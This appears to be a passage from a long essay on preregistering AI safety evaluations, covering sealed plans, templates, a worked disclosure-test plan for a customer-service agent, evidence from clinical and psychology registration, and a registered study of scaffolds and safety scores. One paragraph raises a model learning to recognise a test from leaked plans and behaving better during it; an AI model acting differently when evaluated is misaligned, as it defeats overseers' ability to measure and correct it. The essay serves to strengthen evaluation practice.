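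In the February 2026 version of their paper, Horton and colleagues accept that researchers can easily "prompt hack". They propose publishing the code and repeating each experiment with many variants of the prompt. They did this for a study in which GPT-4 played people of different political views and judged whether a shop could fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They translated the question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten versions with other goods and events, and asked it for ten more designed to change the answers. Right-leaning characters generally found the price rises fairer in every set, though in the translations "liberal" characters were slightly more tolerant than moderates.

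This is a good test of robustness, and having a model write the variants leaves the researchers with fewer choices. But they still decide which variants to request and report, and Thomas and colleagues make the same point about robustness checks in general. Registering the list of variants first would take a few minutes and remove most of the doubt this creates. When experiments are this easy to run, combining registration with robustness checks works better than using either alone.

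Other critics worry about losing flexibility. Surprising behaviour often turns up when researchers are looking for something else, and a plan might discourage them from following it up. Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label it as exploration. They can also register in stages, with rules for what happens next. A plan could state that if agents succeed at fewer than 20% of the pilot tasks, the agents will get 500 more tokens of context.

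Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, objects to this tolerance, arguing that once a plan allows deviations, nobody knows how often the whole procedure would produce a false positive. The severity of a test is roughly how likely it was to expose a claim if the claim were false. Rubin concludes that a plan that allows deviations is no more transparent about severity than having no plan. He has a point about the error rate, because disclosing a deviation doesn't remove it. But researchers who change their minds halfway through a simulation study can usually run the original plan as well, with little extra effort, and publish both results, which is often not possible in experiments on people. A plan for a simulated test can reasonably require this.

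The registered specification may also be arbitrary. With thousands of possible combinations of model, prompt and settings, fixing one in advance doesn't make it representative. Vaccaro agrees that no single study can cover them all, which is one reason to register a range of specifications. The objection of arbitrariness applies equally to unregistered studies, which also report a few specifications out of thousands, but without explaining the choice.

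Vaccaro notes that researchers can register an estimand, a loss function or a decision threshold as easily as a significance test. Most safety tests need this kind of registration because they estimate a rate and compare it with a limit.

Registration also takes work. Pawel, Kook and Reeve acknowledge that registered simulation studies may have a lower chance of publication. But they expect registration to save some work later and to help careful researchers stand out.

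Preregistration has a problem peculiar to AI, which is that a public plan can end up in the training data of the models it is supposed to test. A model might then learn the right answers, or learn to recognise the test and behave better during it. Researchers can avoid publishing the plan before the test by using a registry that keeps it private. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), the Open Science Framework allows an embargo of four years, and AsPredicted lets plans stay private indefinitely. Researchers can also publish only the plan's hash and reveal the text after the test. They should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, so that no one can guess a short plan and check the guess against the hash.

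Secrecy can itself allow selective reporting, because a developer could seal ten plans with ten different limits and later reveal only the one that the system passed. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and that the Open Science Framework makes every plan public when its embargo ends. A hash on the developer's own website offers neither protection, so a sealed plan belongs with a registry or another independent body that can report how many plans the developer has sealed.

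Researchers can publish most of a plan immediately, because knowing the failure limit, the number of runs or the rule for crashed runs wouldn't help a model pass. They need to seal only the scenarios, the synthetic user's instructions and the judge's scoring guide.

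## Writing the protocol: existing templates and a worked example

A plan, whether public or sealed, is only useful if it fixes the choices that could change the result. To write one, evaluators can draw on a template for simulation studies, a template for experiments with AI agents, a step-by-step protocol, a long checklist, and at least one finished study with a locked plan. Each covers something the others leave out.

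### What each template makes an evaluator fix

ADEMP-PreReg, by Siepe and colleagues, has the strictest requirements on simulation error. Researchers state how they will calculate the Monte Carlo standard error, how many repetitions they will run, and whether that number comes from a calculation, a computing limit or a rule of thumb. They also state how they will handle missing results and whether they have already run preliminary simulations. Giving reasons for the data-generating values and defining acceptable performance are optional. The template has no questions about judge models, because statistical simulations don't need them.

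Anyone who adapts the template should be careful with the decision rule in its filled-in example. Under this rule, method X beats method Y if X's power minus one standard error is higher than Y's power plus one standard error. Both methods in the example analyse the same simulated datasets, which makes the comparison more precise. If researchers applied the rule to two AI systems tested in separate runs, they would declare a winner between equally good systems about 16% of the time.

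PREP-Eval has six phases: goals and objectives, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at step 3.2 and complete the registration at step 6.4 with a final report that explains every deviation. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to justify almost every choice, and they don't accept a benchmark's popularity as sufficient justification. But evaluators run pilots and set up the judge in phase 4, after registration. In phase 5, they may revise the analysis plan and the exclusion rules after a first look at the data, if they document the changes. A developer could therefore follow PREP-Eval and still choose the exclusion rule that lets its system pass, though readers could see that it had done so.

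One example in PREP-Eval reconstructs a plan for a customer-service agent from a published study. The plan names the metrics and the six versions to compare, but not the margin by which the new design must outperform the others. The team would also consider further experiments if the first one "yields meaningful results", but the plan doesn't define "meaningful". The original researchers hadn't registered a plan, so Carro and colleagues had only the published paper to work from. Even so, the example shows how easily a plan can leave a decision until after the results are in.

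Vaccaro's template would catch that gap because it requires explicit rules for moving between stages in staged designs. Researchers using it also register the judge's version and instructions, what they will do if judges disagree or refuse to answer, and how they will treat refused, malformed or filtered responses. Vaccaro's description doesn't mention testing the judge against human labels or justifying the number of runs.

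Of the four, the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete as written. Reuel and colleagues derived it from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and it is a draft for experts to review. Evaluators would register twice, once before building the test and once before running it. The second plan would include thresholds, decision rules and allowed deviations. However, the online tool based on this work has no fields for pilot runs or commitments made before a test. Reuel and colleagues leave these to preregistration systems that a card can link to, because they didn't want to demand information that developers rarely publish. Of the results they collected, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

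| Template | Reasons for the simulated situations | Simulation error and number of runs | Validation of the judge | Pilot history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEMP-PreReg | Optional | Both, with the basis for the number | Absent | Yes |
| PREP-Eval | Yes, for the chosen method and dataset | Target precision, but no item for the number of runs | Quality checks, after registration | Pilots follow registration |
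| Vaccaro's template | Exact prompts, but no reasons mentioned | Not mentioned | Version and instructions, but no accuracy test mentioned | Yes, including the number of prompts tried |
| Evaluation Cards checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes, against independent checks | Yes, but not in the online tool |

The finished study, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), tests physics reasoning. Zhang gave three models descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as one where force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration. The models had to work out the laws, write them down precisely, make predictions and look for their own mistakes. Zhang made the preregistrations tamper-evident, so any later change would leave a trace, and published the prompts, responses and judges' verdicts.

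Version control software such as Git can provide a lock of this kind. It gives each saved version a hash that depends on the content and on all earlier versions, so editing an old version changes its hash and every later one. But the author can set the dates on these versions to anything, so the author needs to send the latest hash to a registry or another outsider before the test starts.

### The UK institute's practice

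The UK AI Security Institute tests models from major companies, in some cases before release. According to Carro and colleagues, the institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality, but it gives few details of how it preregisters. The claim about speed is a little surprising, since Carro and colleagues consider their own protocol a poor fit for very short timelines. A likely explanation is that a team that runs similar tests repeatedly can reuse most of its last plan, while a team writing its first plan has to make every decision from scratch.

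UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes some related practices. The institute calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts. It uses one set of tasks to work out how to get the best performance from a model and another for the test itself, because reusing the same tasks can overstate what the model can do. It also wanted to define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold, but in 2024 this was still a long-term goal. The fastest tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, so a plan that takes a month to write would be of little use for them.

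### A plan for a customer-service agent

Suppose a mobile phone company wants to release an agent that answers customers in a chat window. It can look up any account, and the company worries that the agent will give one customer's information to another.

The *aim* is to decide whether to release the agent. The company will release it only if the upper 95% limit on the disclosure rate is below 2%. The threshold can be this high because every test conversation gives the agent an opportunity to disclose something, and such conversations are uncommon in practice. If they make up one in 500 chats, a 2% rate would mean one disclosure in 25,000 chats. The plan includes this reasoning so that others can dispute it. If the agent fails, the company may improve it and try again, but only with 60 new scenarios, and it must publish both results.

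The *data-generating mechanism* starts with 60 scenarios, which combine four kinds of customer, five kinds of data and three ways of asking. The customer may be a stranger, a former partner, a relative, or someone who has mistyped their own account number. They want an address, a phone number, a bill, call records or payment details. They ask directly, claim to have permission, or slip the question into an ordinary request. The company states in the plan that it took the kinds of customer and data from a year of privacy complaints. Each of three synthetic-user models plays each scenario 20 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. The company does these in 20 rounds, each covering all 180 combinations of model and scenario once in random order.

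| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Agent | Dated model identifier, all settings, and a hash of the files with its instructions and tools |
| Synthetic users | Two models with downloadable weights and one hosted model, all at temperature 1, with exact versions |
| Users' instructions | Full text for each scenario, sealed until the test ends |
| Environment | 2,000 invented customers, with a database that resets after every run |
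| Length | At most 15 messages from the agent |
| Judge | Dated identifier, settings and full instructions, and the same for a reserve judge |
| Pilot history | Six versions of the users' instructions, and 400 conversations in ten other scenarios, with four disclosures |

The *estimand* is the probability that the agent reveals at least one fact about another customer in a conversation of this kind, with equal weight for every scenario and synthetic user. Confirming a correct guess counts as a disclosure, but repeating what the user has just typed doesn't.

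The *method* is the complete agent, which runs on a hosted model. The company also builds a leaky version, instructed to answer any question about any account. Before registration, the company runs this version in every scenario to check that a disclosure is possible there and to collect examples for testing the judge.

The *performance measure* is the share of runs with a disclosure. The other customers' records contain invented details that appear nowhere else, so a program can search the agent's messages for them. A judge model looks for hints and paraphrases that the program would miss. Two people then read every transcript that the program or the judge model flags, and a disclosure counts only if they confirm it.

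This procedure removes false alarms but can still miss disclosures. The company therefore tests the program and judge together on 200 transcripts that each contain a disclosure. If they find 190, the estimated sensitivity is 95%, and the lower end of its 95% interval is 91%. Under the plan, the company divides the number of confirmed disclosures by this lower figure, so 27 confirmed disclosures would count as almost 30.

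The company does not exclude any run because of what the synthetic user or the agent said. If a run crashes, the company scores the messages the agent had already sent, because a real customer would have read them. It repeats a run only if the crash came before the agent's first message, and logs both attempts. It also reports the disclosure rate with all interrupted runs counted as failures.

### Calculating the upper limit

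Each scenario has 60 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.1 = 6.9, so the 3,600 runs are worth about 520 independent ones. Suppose the agent discloses something in 36 runs, or 1%. By the normal approximation, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

0.01 + 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99/520) ≈ 0.019

The agent would pass with an upper limit of 1.9%. But 1% of 520 is only about five disclosures, and the normal approximation is poor with so few. It treats the uncertainty as symmetrical, although the true rate could be much further above 1% than below it. The Wilson interval handles rare events better, and the same data fail with it:

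| Formula | Upper end of a two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.86% | 1.72% |
| Wilson | 2.28% | 2.01% |

A plan that says only "upper 95% limit below 2%" would let the company choose among these four figures after seeing the data. The plan should specify the Wilson formula and the two-sided interval. With 520 effective runs, the agent then passes if it makes at most 28 disclosures, after correcting for those that the program and judge miss.

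The correlation of 0.1 is also uncertain, because four disclosures in the pilot runs are far too few to estimate it. If all 36 disclosures in the main test came from three scenarios, 12 in each, the estimated correlation would be about 0.18. The runs would then be equivalent to about 310 independent runs, and the Wilson limit would be 2.9%. The plan should therefore require the company to calculate the effective number of runs from the differences between the 60 scenarios, and to use that number or 520, whichever is lower. The cap is needed because a test with few disclosures can make the correlation look smaller than it is.

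The company should also calculate how likely a good agent is to pass. With this design, an agent with a true disclosure rate of 1%, half the limit, would pass at best about a third of the time. Spreading the same 3,600 runs over 240 scenarios, with five runs of each combination, would make them as informative as 1,500 independent runs and raise the agent's chance of passing to about 85%. Writing the 180 extra scenarios would probably take less work than repairing an agent that failed even though its true rate was well below the limit.

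### When the test does not go to plan

Siepe and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Vaccaro all accept deviations if the researchers report and explain them. That isn't strict enough for a release decision, because a company can explain almost any change that helps its agent pass. The plan should list the likely problems and the response to each. Whoever decides whether a problem has occurred should not know how many disclosures there have been.

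**The hosted model changes.** After 11 rounds, the provider replaces the model behind the agent. Every round covers all the combinations, so the company already has 1,980 balanced runs of the old version. These give about as much information as 470 independent runs, only slightly less than the full 3,600 would give, because the later rounds repeat the same scenarios. The company could report a sound result for the old version, but its customers will use the new one. The plan therefore requires it to publish the old result separately and run all 20 rounds again with the new version, without pooling the two. This rule applies whatever the first 11 rounds showed, because a restart gives the agent a second chance.

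If the provider changes the hosted synthetic user instead, the company switches to a reserve model and repeats all 1,200 of that user's runs. It registers the order of the reserve models in advance, much as Thomas and colleagues register which future models are eligible.

**The judge proves unreliable.** If the leaky agent's disclosures are blatant, a judge that finds them may still overlook subtle ones. Zhang found that judges reliable in one invented physical world were not necessarily reliable in another. Under the plan, people therefore read 300 random transcripts that neither the program nor the judge flagged. If they find two in which the agent refused to give an address but mentioned the town, that would suggest about 24 missed disclosures in the whole test, nearly as many as the agent is allowed in total.

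Even one missed disclosure in this sample triggers the registered response. The reserve judge scores all the stored transcripts again, and people check another 300 that it didn't flag. If they find a disclosure it missed, people read all 3,600 transcripts, which would take about 180 hours at three minutes each. The company publishes the results from both judges. A sample with no missed disclosures is only a rough check, because up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts could still contain one.

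Zhang used two judges and sent a round to a human auditor if the judges disagreed in more than 25% of cases. That rule would be useless here because, if the agent discloses something in 1% of runs, the judges could disagree about every disclosure and still disagree on only 1% of the transcripts.

**One scenario is impossible to complete.** The user wants to change an order that the database lists as cancelled. This scenario stays in the test because real customers also ask for impossible things, and an agent that can't find the right order may open someone else's.

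If the other customer's record were missing from the database, however, the agent would have nothing to disclose and would pass all 60 runs automatically. The trial with the leaky agent should reveal this before registration, but someone could still break the file later. In that case, the company replaces the scenario with the first one on a registered reserve list, runs it 60 times, and reports the result with and without the replacement. The company can replace a scenario only if the defect is visible in the files, not because the agent did unusually badly in it.

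If a problem arises that nobody foresaw, the company records what it changed, when and why. It also reports the registered analysis if that is still possible. If it isn't, the company can publish its findings as exploratory, but it needs to run a new test before it can release the agent.

### Who could hold the plans

Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive registrations and how to handle confidential information. The phone company could use COS's public registry, but a registry doesn't usually check whether the plan is any good or whether the company followed it.

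Journals and conferences can have reviewers do that. Vaccaro proposes that journals and conferences ask authors whether they preregistered and, if not, why not, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. Funding agencies could make registration a condition of a grant, as some already do for clinical trials. These measures would work well for academic studies of AI behaviour and for tests of new evaluation methods, but would do little for the phone company, which does not plan to publish a paper.

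An outside auditor suits the company better. The auditor could keep the 60 scenarios sealed, hide the number of disclosures until the last round, and decide whether a defect justifies replacing a scenario. It could also inspect the server logs for earlier runs, which a registry can't do. But if the company pays the auditor and can hire another one next time, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Depositing the rest of the plan in a public registry would let others check the auditor's decisions.

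Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and some already work with them before release. Official guidance is also moving in this direction. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, calls on evaluators to explain what they measured, how, and why the method suits the purpose. NAAIMES makes designing an evaluation protocol a separate step. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) treats preregistration as the gold standard at the design stage. According to *PRML*, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. *PRML* is the page of a project that develops tamper-evident commitments for AI evaluations, so it has an interest in the idea.

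An institute could hold the plans for testing the most dangerous capabilities, where even the scenarios may be too sensitive to share with a private auditor. It is unlikely to have enough staff to hold the plans for testing every customer-service agent. When an institute runs a test itself, it should deposit its plan with someone else, such as a partner institute in another country.

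## What registration has changed where it has been tried

A registered plan makes a difference only if researchers follow it, or if someone notices when they don't. Medicine and psychology have long experience with following registered plans and with detecting departures from them. In AI safety, at least one researcher has registered a large evaluation and published a log of its departures from the plan.

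### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). The trials' investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

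Anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain this striking drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that later trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often as earlier ones did, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials. They say their data cannot show that registration caused the decline.

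Investigators probably registered many of the 25 later trials while the trials were already running, because 18 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Registering at that stage can still stop investigators from choosing the main outcome after they have seen the final results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering a plan before the first patient enrols.

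The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from the later trials themselves. In 12 of the 25, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that measure the main outcome, up to 14 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. Earlier investigators had the opportunity to choose their outcomes this way, though this doesn't prove that they did. Seven of the 30 earlier papers named no main outcome.

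However, the treatment reduced deaths from any cause in five of the earlier trials but in at most one of the later ones. Investigators can't easily redefine death to suit their data, so the treatments themselves may have become harder to prove effective, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

### Outcomes that changed despite registration

By 2015, registration was routine for trials in leading medical journals. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published in six weeks, comparing each article with the outcomes the investigators had specified before the trial began.

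Goldacre and colleagues found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained an average of 5.4 new outcomes each that were not identified as new. Goldacre and colleagues did not object to changes themselves. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change, and they disclosed two outcomes that they had added to their own study.

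The researchers sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that interested readers could compare the article with the plan themselves, though this comparison had taken the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

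The project shows that registration alone doesn't stop people from changing outcomes. It can't show whether the problem would be worse without registration, because it had no unregistered trials for comparison. Not every discrepancy is a sign of bias. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier systematic review in which eight studies examined the direction of outcome changes. The changes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

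An AI developer could make such checks much quicker by registering the analysis program along with the plan. A reader could then run the program on the published scores and see whether it produces the reported failure rate. Checking that the developer used the registered scenarios and judge would still take a person some time.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

Psychologists have compared registered and unregistered studies from the same period, which avoids the main weakness of the heart trial data. The largest difference is for Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Scheel and colleagues (2021) found a positive result for the first hypothesis in 44% of Registered Reports and in 96% of 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles.

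That difference can't be credited to the plan alone. Journals that accept a Registered Report before the results exist can't reject it for a null result, whereas many null results from ordinary studies are never published. Reviewers also improve the plans, and authors may use the format for hypotheses they consider doubtful.

Van den Akker and colleagues left out Registered Reports to isolate the effect of the plan. They took 193 studies that had earned a prize or a badge for preregistration and paired each with an unregistered study from the same year whose article cited similar literature. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, and more of them included a calculation of the sample size needed.

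A 2024 paper by van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 pairs of studies, and its results don't support the claims that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Advocates of preregistration sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. Vaccaro, for example, makes both claims and cites this paper among the evidence.

It doesn't show that ordinary preregistration is useless either, because larger samples can raise the share of positive results even when false positives fall. Suppose half of all tested hypotheses are true. Unregistered studies detect 50% of the true effects and, through flexible analysis, get positive results for 20% of the false hypotheses, so 35% of their results are positive. Registered studies have larger samples and detect 80% of the true effects, but get positive results for only 5% of the false hypotheses. Their share of positive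 results is higher, at 42.5%, although they produce only a quarter as many false positives.

Other comparisons did find fewer positive results in registered work. Van den Akker and colleagues describe two from psychology, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues, both of which included Registered Reports. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies that looked for links between brain measures and psychological traits, and 26 of those studies mentioned a preregistration.

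| Comparison | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart trials | 8% | 57% | All the registered trials are more recent |
| Registered Reports (Scheel and colleagues) | 44% | 96% | Journals accept them before seeing the results |
| Psychology articles (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 64% | 79% | Includes Registered Reports |
| Psychology studies (Toth and colleagues) | 48% | 66% | Includes Registered Reports |
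| Brain studies, at least one significant result | 81% | 97% | Only five registered studies lacked a significant result, and all three replications in the sample were registered |
| 193 matched pairs in psychology | No lower than in unregistered studies | | Registered studies had larger samples |

Parapsychologists used a forerunner of the Registered Report long before mainstream psychologists did. Wiseman and Watt (2026) note in *Study preregistration* that these reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles in the field. This case is unusually useful because most scientists doubt that parapsychological effects exist. If they are right, a lower share of significant results means fewer false positives.

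The evidence for Registered Reports is fairly good, although it can't separate the effect of the plan from the effects of the review and the promise to publish. The evidence for ordinary preregistration is mixed, and one likely reason is that psychologists often don't follow their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. Only two had no deviations from the plan. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none.

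### A registered study of scaffolds

Most safety benchmarks put questions directly to a model, but companies often deploy models inside scaffolds. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether the scores still hold there, after registering the hypotheses, the scoring and the analysis on the Open Science Framework. The study covers six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, in four configurations:

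- **Direct:** the model answers the question with no scaffold.
- **ReAct:** the model can alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately, and then combines the answers.

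The four benchmarks test whether models show social bias (BBQ), repeat common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refuse the right requests (XSTest combined with OR-Bench), and are sycophantic, which here means agreeing with the user's stated opinions. Together they contain 2,617 fixed questions, so there is no synthetic user to specify. Six models, each run in four configurations, gave 62,808 responses, of which 60,112 remained after exclusions.

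A program scored the three multiple-choice benchmarks by extracting the chosen answer. Only the refusal benchmark, which accounted for about 19% of responses, needed a judge model. To blind the judge, software gave each response a random identifier and removed traces of the scaffold, the model's reasoning and anything that named the model. The judge therefore had less opportunity to favour a particular model or configuration.

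Gringras also wanted to be able to conclude that a scaffold makes no important difference. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because failure to find a difference may only mean the study was too small. The registered plan therefore set an equivalence margin of two percentage points, the smallest difference Gringras thought could plausibly affect a deployment decision. A scaffold counts as equivalent to direct questioning if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points.

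Models gave a safe answer to 75.9% of questions when asked directly. Map-reduce lowered this by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer per 14 questions. The other two scaffolds each lowered it by 0.8 points, with intervals of about −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for multi-agent. Both are equivalent to direct questioning by the registered standard, although the differences are statistically significant. With a margin of one point, neither would have counted as equivalent. Registration prevented anyone from setting the margin after seeing these intervals, when they could have called the two scaffolds either equivalent or harmful.

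The averages hide large differences between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | −0.2 (equivalent) | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Misconceptions | +0.6 (equivalent) | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Refusals | −5.2 | −0.5 (equivalent) | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (equivalent) | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All questions | −0.8 (equivalent) | −0.8 (equivalent) | −7.3 |

The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent overall mainly because a large loss on the bias benchmark nearly cancels out a gain on the misconceptions benchmark. On bias questions where the passage contains the answer, its accuracy fell from 85% to 68%. A company whose product resembles one benchmark more than the others should therefore ignore the average. Effects also differed between models on the same questions. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 resisted sycophancy 16.8 points less often and Llama 4 18.8 points more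 often.

Gringras used specification curves to test how much the results depend on the analysis. The main curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. A broader, exploratory curve has 384 specifications, and map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 91% of the 256 that include it. The multi-agent results vary much more with the analysis. In the exploratory curve, 74% of specifications show a significant improvement in safety, whereas the main analysis shows a slight decline.

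The plan also included a specific prediction for each benchmark. Only the prediction that the multi-agent scaffold would reduce sycophancy held up. Gringras had expected scaffolds to leave scores on the misconceptions benchmark unchanged, for instance, but map-reduce lowered them by 19 points. Without a registered plan, a researcher could easily have left out the wrong predictions or rewritten them to fit the results.

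### Where the study departed from its plan

Gringras published a log of deviations. The main ones are:

| Registered plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| A mixed-effects model that allows for differences in difficulty between questions | A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by question |
| Five models | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added before unblinding |
| Up to 1,024 tokens of output for direct answers and 2,048 with a scaffold | 1,024 for all configurations, because of a configuration error |
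| About 1,000 to 2,000 specifications | 18 in the main curve and 384 in the exploratory one |

The first two deviations probably did little harm. The choice of regression can't affect the −7.3-point figure, which is a difference between two percentages. It could affect the p-values, which matters more for the two small differences, and Gringras did not fit the registered model for comparison. Mistral lost 6.1 points under map-reduce, close to the average, so adding it changed the main result only slightly.

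The token limit is more worrying, because a low limit does more harm to scaffolds that need longer answers. Of the 625 empty responses that Gringras excluded, 519 had reached the limit. A non-empty answer cut off before the model stated its choice would count as unsafe. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, Opus 4.6 lost 14.7 points under map-reduce when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and 10.7 points when they were excluded. The log doesn't show how many of the unreadable answers were cut short by the token limit.

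"All 18 specifications" is less impressive than it sounds, because the main specification curve varies only three of the 29 analytic choices listed in the plan. It leaves out the scoring method, which turned out to matter. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras scored refusals by keyword search instead of using the registered judge model. Returning to the judge model changed four of five exploratory findings. In one of them, an apparent 14.2-point fall in DeepSeek's score under a scaffold became a 3.6-point rise.

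This correction is probably the clearest benefit of registration in the study. The keyword scoring happened despite registration, but because it departed from the registered plan, someone could notice and reverse it. Without a plan, keyword matching would have looked like one reasonable method among several.

The plan for a second registered phase called for fresh questions, but all 600 questions also occur in the main study, and Gringras did not run the registered statistical tests. Gringras calls the results descriptive but still labels this phase "pre-registered" in the paper's overview of the datasets. Readers should therefore check what a registration covers before trusting a result more because of it.

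### What the plan could not catch

The most serious error was in the registered plan. Its sycophancy benchmark consisted of 500 questions from a collection that Anthropic had written with the help of language models, but the questions came from the wrong part of the collection. They asked about facts, such as whether the model uses a self-attention mechanism, and so did not test whether the model resists a user's opinions. After discovering this, Gringras added 500 real sycophancy questions in an addendum to the registration and kept the old ones as a control without safety content.

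Time-stamping a plan doesn't show whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Someone who read ten of this benchmark's questions would probably have noticed that it didn't, so outside reviewers should see the test material as well as the plan. The replacement was sensible and fully disclosed, but the study's most striking difference between models, the 35.6-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, comes from a benchmark that wasn't in the original plan.

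The models also weren't always the ones the plan named. All 2,000 sycophancy responses attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras excluded them. In a small side experiment with commercial agent software, a faulty scoring program read the word "I" at the start of a sentence as answer option I, which inflated the gap between two products from 15 points to 48. The specification curve didn't reveal the fault, which Gringras found by reading the raw responses next to their scores.

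Another problem affects the main result. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question into parts, the copies answering the parts almost never received the answer options, so they were taking a different test from the model that answered directly. Gringras therefore reran map-reduce on 200 questions and gave every copy the options. Opus 4.6 had answered 189 of them safely when asked directly and 157 under the original map-reduce. With the options restored, it answered 186 safely. Restoring the options reversed between 40% and 91% of the drop in safe answers for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

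The 7.3-point drop is therefore real for anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold, but it is poor evidence that map-reduce makes models less safe in general, because the comparison fixed at registration partly measured whether the answer options reached the model.

This discovery led to an experiment in which Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The share of safe answers was 4.8 points higher in the open-ended version for bias, 5.7 points higher for misconceptions and 19.6 points higher for sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the open-ended score was 9.2 points lower. The format also changed which model resisted sycophancy most often. It was GPT-5.2 with multiple-choice questions (57%, compared with 42% for Opus 4.6) and Opus 4.6 with open-ended questions (75%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.2).

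Gringras labeled this experiment exploratory because it was designed after the main results were known, although the design was fixed before the new data were collected. The scoring method also changed with the answer format. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open ones, so a lenient judge could account for part of the gaps. Even so, the result may be the most useful finding in the paper, and a researcher who ran only the registered analyses would have missed it.

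The plan also could not remove a conflict of interest. Gringras built the testing software mainly with the help of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When Opus 4.6 is excluded from the analysis, the effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points, and the differences for the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Blinding and shared code reduce the risk that the software suits one model better than the rest, but Gringras still recommends that an independent team repeat the study using software built with a different model.

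### How common registered safety evaluations are

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation but gives no count. Gringras has registered at least one other evaluation, IatroBench, which tests whether models withhold medical information. It found that models gave a patient less information than a doctor about the same case.

Researchers have registered tests of AI capabilities too, and some had similar difficulties. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on five models and predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Starace reported that the results contradicted this prediction. But the plan had called for the models' reasoning mode, which Starace switched off to control costs, and one scaffold had different tools from the other two. A software fault also stopped many runs. For Claude Opus 4.7 on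 the harder tasks, the best and worst scaffolds differ by 14 points if the interrupted runs count as failures and by 28 if they are excluded. Starace reports both figures, but the abstract gives only the larger one.

Counting registered safety evaluations would be difficult. A search of public registries could miss evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, which publishes few details of its plans. Many papers also lack the information needed to check whether a plan was written before the evaluation. Gringras cites an audit of 4,766 academic papers that evaluate language models, in which only 18.4% stated when the evaluation took place.

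A count of registered evaluations would also help show whether registration works in this field. The matched comparison in psychology used 193 registered studies. A similar comparison for AI safety would need about as many registered evaluations, each paired with an unregistered test of a similar system for the same behaviour. If developers report selectively, the registered tests should show higher failure rates.

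## When the fixed simulation does not resemble deployment

Researchers can honestly report the failure rate from a registered test and still be wrong about how often the system fails in use. Gringras registered a sycophancy benchmark that didn't test sycophancy, and researchers can make the same kind of mistake when they choose the simulated users, tools and situations.

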